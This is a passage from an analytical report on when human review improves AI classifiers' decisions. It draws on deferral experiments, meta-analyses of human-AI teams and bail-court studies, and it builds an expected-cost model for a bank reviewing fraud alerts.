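Showing the prediction without a notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong, to 41.9%. In both cases, it changed about one in six of the answers that it could change, so people were about equally willing to follow right and wrong predictions. The loss was larger than the gain because there were more answers to change when the prediction was wrong. In the terms of the previous section, *a* and *p* were about equal, so the prediction pulled people's accuracy towards the model's, which was lower.

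Some of this reliance was reasonable, because the model had been right in nine of the ten practice examples and participants could not have known that it would be right on only half of the test photographs. Participants seem to have taken a notice alongside the prediction as a warning. People who saw only the prediction did worse than chance on the model's errors, while accuracy in the other three conditions averaged 50.6%.

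The harm was this large partly because the set of photographs was balanced. If the model had been right on 57.7% of them, as it was across all deferred photographs, the same gains and losses would have lowered people's accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. Showing the prediction would have helped if the model's accuracy had been above about 63%. But a system defers the cases on which its accuracy is low, so its predictions are least likely to be useful on those cases.

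People were more easily influenced when they were unsure, as the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues had suggested. The prediction increased agreement with the model by 11.6 points for less confident judgments and by 4.5 points for more confident ones.

### When the machine answers only some of the questions

When a case raises several questions, the machine may answer some and defer the others to a reviewer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous loss of lung function. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing, then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination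 of the three conditions.

Each clinician handled three cases without AI, then six with it. In the six cases with AI, 125 clinicians saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. For the other 134, the AI withheld some of these scores and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message was not a prediction that the condition was absent.

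The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose 28 of the 135 predictions and withheld the scores for those. The AI was right on only about 10% of them. No working system could identify its own errors so well, but this let the researchers study how people respond to deferral separately from how well a machine chooses what to defer. The table shows the results for these 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
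|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses that were right | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed in error | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated nearly all the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Treatment accuracy recovered only partly, from 50% to 55%, compared with 62% without AI, although the remaining gap could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether the rise to 55% was significant, because they compared each AI group only with the cases handled without AI.

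The results for diagnoses fit the expected-cost model much better. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome, was almost the same with the notice as without AI. But clinicians seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose a condition when the AI deferred. They missed more conditions and wrongly diagnosed fewer, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Neither change was statistically significant, but both fit the rise in missed treatments.

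Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing AI score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with an AI score may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely. Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, so greater perceived difficulty doesn't always lead to the improvement that Bondi and colleagues found.

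Experience with such tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, the rate of missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when it deferred. Among the 78 who had, it rose only from 35% to 37%. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians.

An expected-cost model that treats every error as equally harmful would miss much of the harm. Suppose 200 decisions are deferred, half for patients who need a treatment and half for patients who don't. Clinicians would make 71 errors without AI, 96 with wrong predictions and 83 with the notice. If all errors were equally harmful, deferral would avoid about half of the harm from the wrong predictions, but only about a quarter if a missed treatment did three times as much harm as a needless one. Jabbour and colleagues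 think that undertreatment may well be the more harmful error for these patients.

Withholding predictions still looks worthwhile when the other 107 are included. On those, clinicians' treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% when the AI withheld the incorrect ones. Weighting the two sets by size gives overall accuracies of about 73%, 75% and 77%, compared with about 74% for the AI alone. Withholding would improve accuracy less if the system had to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

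Such a system can still help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment by Noti and Chen in which people assessed the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. The system learned from past human estimates and showed its own risk score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's first estimate. People made better predictions with this system than with one that always showed the score.

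### How deferral affects the advice people do receive

If a machine sometimes gives no advice, people may also respond differently to the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. One group got no advice from the AI on two randomly picked decisions in the middle of the experiment, while the other group always got advice. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

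People who rated their own financial skills highly followed the AI's advice in 53.3% of decisions if it had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. The rest followed it in 68.1% of decisions if it had sometimes been silent and 73.4% if it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that constant advice tires confident people because they have to keep comparing it with their own judgment.

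The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of silence. Each decision had two equally good options, and on two of the middle decisions the always-advising AI recommended a good option the person hadn't chosen, even if they had already picked the other good one. Confident people may have lost patience with that advice in particular. Higher acceptance also isn't the same as higher accuracy. All the advice in this experiment was sound, but if deferring some alerts made a bank's analysts more willing to accept its classifier's answers, they would accept more of the wrong ones too.

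### Too many cases of the same kind

Deferral can also change the mix of cases that reviewers see. A classifier trained on few examples of a category tends to make low-confidence predictions for it, so it defers those cases more often. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which 3.2% showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of the test images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

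The reviewer's cases can still be more balanced than the hospital's X-rays as a whole. If 3.2% of new X-rays also showed a collapsed lung, a reviewer who received 100 deferred images out of 1,000 would see 12 to 15 collapsed lungs, compared with about 3 in a random hundred. The problem is worse when a category is rare in training but common in use. When Pesenti and colleagues cut one category's share of the training images in a collection of galaxy photographs, its share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods and to 67% with the third.

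They then tested how such a mix affects people. They told 226 participants that a model had deferred 150 galaxy photographs to them, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth or had visible features such as spiral arms. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. The photographs came from the same two pools in every group.

| Photographs shown | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all |
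|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the others. In both lopsided groups, participants did worse on the common kind of galaxy and better on the rare one. Pesenti and colleagues found no significant effect of the mix on overall accuracy, but their test weighted the two kinds equally. An organization bears the cost of errors on the cases it actually sends, and the lopsided mix lowered accuracy on those by about ten percentage points.

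Research on visual search would have predicted the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling on the rare kind. Under the prevalence effect, people miss a target, such as a weapon in luggage, more often when it is rare, because they come to expect that it isn't there and stop looking sooner.

Pesenti and colleagues think the test-taker's effect fits better. Students who have answered "B" several times in a row begin to doubt themselves because they expect the right answers to be more evenly spread. The participants' answers are consistent with this. Those who saw 90% smooth galaxies called about 57% of the photographs smooth. They would have called about 67% smooth if they had judged each photograph as the balanced group did, so their answers moved towards an even split and away from the true one.

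The researchers also found that when participants in the lopsided groups switched from one answer to the other, the new answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This didn't happen in the balanced group. The finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a long run in a lopsided set usually consists of the common answer. The next switch is therefore usually to the rare answer, which is more often wrong whatever the person is thinking.

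Accuracy didn't change significantly between the first, second and last 50 photographs, so tiredness and unfamiliarity probably don't explain the result. But participants had no feedback or other way of learning the true mix. Bank analysts who find out which payments were fraudulent might come to expect the right proportion and then start to miss the rare kind instead, as the prevalence effect predicts. The direction of the error may therefore depend on what reviewers expect, and a test on a balanced set of alerts wouldn't reveal either problem.

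### When deferral sends people the right cases

Deferral can also send people cases they are good at. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found that people performed better and were more satisfied with their work when an AI chose which cases to give them. In their experiment with 196 participants, performance improved whether or not people were told that an AI had delegated the cases.

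They attribute the improvement to self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the task well. But Pesenti and colleagues describe the comparison as one between cases the AI had really deferred and cases picked at random. If the AI picked cases that suited people, accuracy would rise even if nobody's behaviour changed, and doing well might be what raised people's confidence. Under either explanation, an expected-cost model that used people's average accuracy would understate how well they do on the cases they receive.

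Machines may also be better than people at deciding who should take a case. In a 2019 working paper, Alok Gupta and co-authors had people and an AI share a classification task. Together they beat the AI alone when the AI delegated cases to people, even people who performed poorly, but not when people delegated cases to the AI. People tried to delegate sensibly, but they were bad at judging which cases they would get wrong. A bank that lets analysts pick their own alerts may therefore gain less than one whose classifier assigns alerts to them.

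### Reviewers whose accuracy changes over time

Even if deferral has no effect on reviewers, their accuracy may change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of patients without cancer they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, so the false-alarm rate was nearly two thirds higher in the late morning. Specificity doesn't measure how many cancers the radiologists found, and that may have changed too.

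Mou and colleagues also looked for drift in the crowdworkers' labels in CIFAR-10H and found nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Each annotator labelled 200 images, so the collection must include about 2,500 people. Among that many, chance alone could produce a few falls of that size, so the nine cases do not show that large declines are common.

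An accurate average error rate can still lead to bad deferral decisions. Suppose a bank's analyst errs on 6% of alerts in the morning and 14% in the afternoon, averaging 10%. As before, deferral is worthwhile only if the classifier's chance of error is more than two percentage points above the analyst's. A model that uses the average would therefore defer an alert only when the classifier's chance of error is above 12%. In the morning, it would keep an alert with a 10% chance of error that should go to the analyst. In the afternoon, it would defer an alert with a 14% chance of error, even though the analyst is just as likely to be wrong. If the bank had tested its analysts only in the morning, it would overestimate the value of review in the afternoon.

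Mou and colleagues trained a deferral system to account for these changes. It learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually varies over a session, and it can also use recent results on deferred cases. With simulated reviewers who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, the system's accuracy on images was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than that of ordinary learning to defer. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern, since removing all feedback on recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains of 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

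These answers came from people who had labelled images without a deferral system, so the experiment can't show how reviewers would respond to one. For the X-ray experiment, the researchers also exaggerated the drift to make the differences between methods clearer. A real system would learn about a reviewer's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If it stopped sending cases to a tired analyst, it couldn't detect when the analyst had recovered.

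### Which way the estimate moves

These effects matter most when the reviewer is only slightly better than the machine, which is common on cases that both find hard. Suppose a bank defers 200 alerts on which its classifier errs 40% of the time. In a test on the same alerts, its analysts erred 30% of the time when they weren't told about the deferral. Review should then prevent 20 errors, saving 10,000, at a cost of 2,000. The table shows how the net saving of 8,000 would change if the analysts reacted as strongly as the people in the experiments.

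| What changes | Change in accuracy | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8,000 |
| Analysts see a deferral notice (wildlife photographs) | +3.5 points | 11,500 |
| Analysts see the prediction without a notice (wildlife photographs) | −2 points | 6,000 |
| The machine defers some questions and answers others (treatment decisions) | −7 points | 1,000 |
| Nine tenths of the alerts are of one kind (galaxies) | −10 points | −2,000 |

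The deferral notice makes review more valuable than the bank's model predicted, and the other three changes make it less valuable. The amounts are only illustrations, because each comes from a different task and the seven-point fall could be due to chance. But each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1,000 on this batch, so a bank that tests its analysts on the right alerts could still badly misjudge the value of review if the test conditions differ from their working conditions.

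## How much accuracy human review adds across experiments and in courts

Each experiment described so far covers one task. Combining many experiments gives a better idea of whether human review usually helps, but the answer depends on what the researchers compared the review with.

### Compared with the person or with the machine

In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's predictions. The AI alone was right 73% of the time. An organization that could have automated the task would have paid for human review and got four more errors per hundred cases.

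*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares this result with one from a bird-identification experiment by the same researchers, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI improved people's accuracy on both tasks, but only the bird task showed complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. Many studies report only the improvement over people alone. That is the right comparison where law or ethics rules out full automation. If the organization is free to automate, people reviewing the AI's output have to be more accurate than the AI alone.

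Comparing review with the better of people alone and the machine alone is stricter, but it is the same as a comparison with automation only when the machine is better. When people are better, a team can do worse than people alone and still beat the machine. If people and AI together had identified 78% of the birds, for example, they would have done worse than people alone but five percentage points better than the AI.

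### The 2024 meta-analysis

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues statistically combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on AI that classifies or predicts. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions or outcomes, so the analysis includes 370 comparisons, called effect sizes.

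The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much performance varies between participants, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A positive g means people with AI did better than whatever they were compared with.

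A bank can't put g directly into an expected-cost model. A g of 0.5 is a gain of 4 percentage points if the standard deviation of its analysts' accuracy is 8 points, but a gain of only 1 point if the standard deviation is 2. With the prices in the earlier examples, review has to raise accuracy by 2 points to pay for itself, so the same g could mean a profit or a loss.

| People with AI, compared with | All results (370) | AI better alone (249) | People better alone (121) |
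|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two alone. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.23 runs from −0.39 to −0.07. (Some figures in the last two columns should be identical and differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.)

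The comparison with the AI alone matters most to an organization considering automation. Its average of 0.30 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. That average includes very large gains from adding a person to an AI that was worse than people, but few organizations would consider letting such an AI decide alone. When the AI was better than people, adding a person usually made the results worse.

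Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The two tasks in the earlier table fit this idea. The estimates below assume that each question had two possible answers and that people's errors were independent of the AI's. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. On the hotel reviews, they settled about 60% correctly, compared with 69% if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

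The results also vary widely around the averages. In the comparison with the better party, an estimated 97.7% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) was due to something other than chance in sampling participants. In the 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, people with AI beat the better party 44% of the time and the AI alone 52% of the time. If we knew only that a bank planned to have people review an AI's decisions, we could hardly predict whether review would make them more accurate.

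### The 2026 update on generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them newer than those in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

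Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come from studies that also tested the AI alone. The other effect sizes, more than 90% of the total, can't show whether adding a person to the AI was worthwhile. The experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ from the rest in other ways.

The confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely, so the change doesn't show that teams are getting worse. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results changes the newer figure to −0.20. In the first analysis, the average rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues cautiously called a possible sign of progress, but the newer studies don't continue that rise.

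Heterogeneity was again very high, with an I² of 93.8% for the comparison with the better party. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and equal gains in these are not worth the same. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the 0.53 may be too high. The researchers found no significant sign of this bias in the comparison with the better party.

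AI agents did most of the update. They followed citations to 15,495 records, selected 2,403 based on titles and abstracts, read the papers they could find and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and also had a model from another company check samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers note that models from different families may still make similar errors, so the second model's agreement is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

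### When people and machines divide the work

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job. Compared with whichever of the two did better alone, the combination had an average effect size (g) of 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

One of the three was the delegation experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, where people and the AI together were right on 84% of images, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient before it made the assessment. The AI was right 93% of the time with their feedback and 87% without it, while therapists alone were right 75% of the time. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited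 summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared with both people alone and whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is encouraging for deferral, which is one way to divide work. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis. The experiments that divided the work may have done better because of their tasks rather than the division itself.

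The results for explanations were less consistent. In 2024, adding an explanation or a confidence level to the AI's answer did not significantly change either comparison. In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but this doesn't show that they helped reviewers improve on the AI.

### Why a pooled loss doesn't reveal its cause

A human reviewer and a machine together can make more errors than the machine alone, for several reasons. Suppose three banks each have a classifier that is wrong on 100 of 1,000 alerts, and after human review each bank has 120 errors.

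| Main problem | Errors analysts would catch without seeing the answer | Errors they catch when they see it | Right outputs they spoil | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 70 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Shared errors | 10 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Unwarranted distrust | 70 | 70 | 90 | 120 |

The three banks would look the same in a meta-analysis that records only final accuracy, but they need different remedies. The first bank might hide the classifier's answer until its analysts have decided. That wouldn't help the second, whose analysts need information the classifier lacks. Analysts at the third bank need to accept more of the classifier's answers, so warning them about automation bias could make the bank's results worse.

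Anchoring can't fully explain why a team does worse than its machine, because reviewers who accepted every answer would match the machine's accuracy. To do worse on right-or-wrong decisions, they must change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The loss in experiments where the AI was better alone is therefore evidence that reviewers overrode too many right answers, as well as catching too few wrong ones. The bank in the first worked example assumed a wrong-override rate of only 2%, and these results cast as much doubt on that figure as on its 90% catch rate.

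Average accuracy can also hide a benefit of human review. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including people may still be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very costly errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual test of complementarity ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort it takes. A team that beat the AI by a tenth of a percentage point would pass the test, even though the bank would lose money on the reviews.

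### A randomized trial in a Wisconsin court

Real decisions are harder to study than experimental ones because the right answer is often unknown. After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial that randomly determined whether the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one.

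The recommendation had a modest influence. The judge's decision differed from it in 30.1% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it and 24.5% of the 948 where the judge did. This is as if the judge had adopted the recommendation in about a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, which is towards the low end of the losses in the experiments with planted errors. The share of people required to post cash bail was about 25% in both groups.

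It is hard to measure whether the decisions improved, because the court sees how people behave after release only if the judge releases them. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment lets researchers compare how often judges require bail needlessly in two groups of cases, even though nobody can say which defendants were affected. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases these people, the records show their good behaviour, but if the judge requires bail from them, the error is hidden. Suppose 60% of cases in one group end in release without bail and good behaviour, but only 58% in the other. The rate of needless bail must then be 2 percentage points higher in the second group.

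Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to compare the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation, and found no significant difference. They also tried to work out when showing the recommendation would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with high risk scores, which reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

The researchers couldn't measure the tool's own accuracy as directly, because it never decided a case. They could see what happened when the tool recommended bail but the judge released the person. In the 7% to 9% of cases where the tool recommended release but the judge required bail, they couldn't see what would have happened if the person had been released without bail. They therefore calculated the best and worst results the data allowed. Even in the best case, following the tool would have led to more needless bail than the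 judge's decisions did. An open language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

Whether the judge did better than the tool depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a wrong release. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the judge was clearly better as long as needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to be violent. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, needless bail has to be at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. Below these ratios, there isn't enough evidence to tell which is better. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless bail would use a ratio of 0.1, so for them the trial doesn't settle whether the judge should keep the decision.

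*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a Harvard Gazette news article on the study, describes it as a test of one judge's track record. The analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. The study is good evidence about how this judge used this tool, but other judges may be less accurate or more easily influenced.

### Judges who override the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared bail judges with an algorithm whose recommendations the judges could override. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it did, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. The researchers also faced the selective labels problem, and they developed statistical methods to estimate accuracy without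 a randomized trial.

If the bank's analysts reversed 50 of the classifier's 1,000 decisions at random, they would add a net of about 40 errors, which would cost the bank 20,000 on top of the cost of the reviews.

Angelova and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the successful judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to very striking events. As in the radiology experiment, people differed widely, so a court that measured only the average would miss the judges whose overrides are worth keeping.

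The Wisconsin judge did better than the tool, while most of the judges in this study did worse than theirs. That judge may resemble the successful 10%, or the Wisconsin tool may have been easier to beat. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, far more often than the judge required it, which greatly worsens its score on any measure that penalizes needless bail.

Recommendations can also change a judge's decisions without changing what the judge believes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases that could have gone either way. This is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone who reoffends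 if the algorithm had recommended release.

The overall effects may look smaller because close cases are only part of a court's work. Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on AI in criminal courts in *Man and Machine* and concluded that AI has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. A small effect on decisions limits both the harm anchoring can do and how far a good algorithm can correct a judge's mistakes.

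## Recalculating the value of review

Published experiments show what analysts' catch rate depends on, and a bank can include those factors in its expected-cost model, even though the experiments don't measure the catch rate of its own analysts.

### A rule with measured rates

The original model used one catch rate and one wrong-override rate for every alert. A corrected model needs a separate pair for each type of case and each display. A type, k, is a group of cases that the bank can recognize in advance, such as alerts on which the classifier is unsure. A display, d, is what the reviewer sees besides the case itself. It might be nothing, a notice that the machine has deferred, or the machine's answer with or without a score. The bank should review cases of type k if:

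e(k) × c(k, d) × L − [1 − e(k)] × w(k, d) × L > r

The first term is the value of the errors that reviewers catch, and the second is the cost of the errors they create. The bank calculates the difference for each display, subtracts the price of review, and picks the display with the highest result. If no display gives a positive result, the classifier should decide those cases alone.

If reviewers never see the machine's answer and their errors are independent of the machine's within each type, this reduces to the original deferral rule.

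### The bank's example again

The table applies the rule to the 1,000 fraud alerts, with the same costs of 500 per error and 10 per review. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors left | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 2% | 28 | 26,000 |
| Some alerts are hard for both | 67.5% | 2% | 50.5 | 14,750 |
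| Anchoring loses half the catches | 33.75% | 2% | 84.25 | −2,125 |
| Anchoring also halves wrong overrides | 33.75% | 1% | 75.25 | 2,375 |

In the third row, review still prevents about 16 errors, but this saves only 7,875 and the reviews cost 10,000. In the last row, analysts spoil nine fewer correct outputs, which saves another 4,500 and turns the loss into a gain. The break-even catch rate falls from 38% to 29% because analysts need to catch fewer errors to offset the ones they introduce. Their actual catch rate, 33.75%, lies between the two.

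All these inputs are illustrative. The split into easy and hard alerts is invented, and no experiment measured the two effects of anchoring on fraud analysts. The assumed loss of half the catches is within the 18% to 71% range from the earlier experiments, though.

The totals also hide a large difference between types of alert. Here is the third row again, split into the 200 hard alerts and the 800 easy ones:

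| | Hard alerts | Easy alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors | 80 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 24 | 9.75 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| Saving from review | 8,800 | −10,925 |

Reviewing everything loses 2,125, but reviewing only the hard alerts would save 8,800. On the easy ones, analysts create more errors than they remove.

The saving of 8,800 depends on the doubtful assumption that analysts wrongly override the classifier on only 2% of the hard alerts it gets right. Analysts working alone are wrong on 40% of hard alerts, so a 2% rate means that they defer to the classifier nearly every time it is right and they would have disagreed. If anchoring halved their wrong overrides, as it halved their catches, the rate would be 20%. They would then spoil as many outputs as they fixed, and the bank would lose the 2,000 it spent on reviews. The saving disappears once the rate passes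 about 17%. A bank in this position should measure the wrong-override rate on hard alerts before anything else.

### When weak review still pays

With a catch rate of 33.75% and a wrong-override rate of 2%, reviewing every alert saves money if an error costs more than about 635. If an error cost 2,000, the same weak review would save 21,500. But no error cost can justify review if the catch rate is below 18%, because analysts then create more errors than they remove. With a wrong-override rate of 1%, that limit is 9%.

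The two kinds of error may also have different costs. Suppose a missed fraud costs 500 and a needless block costs 50. If the classifier marked every payment in the batch for release, its errors would all be missed frauds and the analysts' wrong overrides would all be needless blocks. The weak review would save 5,975. If the classifier marked every payment for blocking, the costs would be reversed and review would lose about 17,300. The bank should therefore treat "release" and "block" cases separately, each with its own costs and rates.

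### Measuring the rates

The most direct method is to put old alerts whose outcomes the bank has since learned into the analysts' ordinary queue. Analysts see them with the classifier's original output, on the usual screen and under the usual time pressure. The bank can then calculate both rates for that display.

These test cases should be rare enough that the mix of alerts stays normal, since analysts who start seeing many errors may become more suspicious. The test may still underrate analysts, because they can't usefully phone a customer about a year-old payment. It may also overrate them, because the bank knows about a missed fraud only if someone noticed it, so the test leaves out errors that the classifier, the analysts and the customer all missed.

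A second method is to let the classifier decide a random share of alerts alone and compare their costs with those of the reviewed alerts. This measures the whole effect of review without separate estimates of c and w, but it needs many alerts. In the third row of the first table, review lowers the error rate from 10% to about 8.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the bank would need roughly 5,300 alerts in each group.

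A bank can also use random assignment to compare displays. *Should I stay or should I show?* gives conditions under which such a comparison measures the value of showing people the machine's advice. For example, the people who see the advice must be similar to those who don't, and each decision must depend only on what the person saw on that case. The second condition may well fail, because Wolczynski and colleagues found that some people accepted advice more readily if the AI had given no advice on some earlier cases. A bank could reduce this problem by giving each analyst the same display for a week instead of changing it with each alert.

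Existing records can also help. Alves and colleagues developed a method that predicts an analyst's chance of error from the features of the alert and needs only one analyst's decision per alert. They note that the prediction can also use other information the analyst saw, such as the classifier's score. But if every analyst saw the score, the records can't show how well the analysts would have done without it.

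### How many errors a test needs

Catch rates are hard to measure because only the machine's errors count towards them. Suppose the bank checks a random sample of 200 reviewed alerts. The classifier was wrong on 20, and the analysts caught 10 of those. A standard formula, Wilson's, gives the 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

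With p = 0.5 and n = 20, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.596 ± 0.239)/1.192, or 30% to 70%. If the wrong-override rate is 2%, the result of reviewing 1,000 alerts could therefore range from a loss of about 4,000 to a saving of about 16,000.

The sample is also too small to estimate the wrong-override rate precisely. If analysts wrongly overrode 4 of the 180 correct outputs, the estimate is 2.2%, with an interval from 0.9% to 5.6%. Each percentage point costs 4,500 per 1,000 alerts, so the cost varies by about 21,000 across this interval. That is slightly more than the variation from the catch rate, even though the catch rate's interval is much wider.

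The bank needs about 384 of the classifier's errors to measure a catch rate of about 50% to within five percentage points. A random sample would need 3,840 alerts to include that many errors if the classifier is wrong on 10% of them, and 38,400 if it is wrong on 1%. Adding known errors to the queue avoids most of this work. So does testing the hard alerts separately, because 960 of them would contain 384 errors.

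Showing the same few errors to many analysts doesn't solve the problem. Bernstein and colleagues' experiment included only four missed cancers, and four others might have been much easier or harder to spot.

If the bank tests more of one type of alert than usual, it has to weight the results by each type's share of the classifier's errors. In the example without anchoring, the 67.5% is 0.8 × 60% for hard alerts plus 0.2 × 97.5% for easy ones.

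### Predicting how people respond to a design

A bank can't test every display on every type of case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes measuring a single curve instead. The method applies to yes-or-no decisions where the AI's probabilities are calibrated. For example, when the AI gives "yes" a 70% probability, the answer is "yes" in 70% of those cases.

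The curve, V(x), is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing that the AI's probability is x. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the cases where the AI's accuracy is higher than V(x) and send the rest to people. A bank that pays for review would send a case to a person only if V(x) exceeded the AI's accuracy by at least r/L, which is 2 percentage points at the prices above.

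V(x) avoids two of the usual model's mistakes. It is based on people who have seen the AI's probability, so it includes any effect this has on their judgment and effort. V(0.5) is based on cases where the AI was unsure, so it reflects how well people do on those cases rather than on average.

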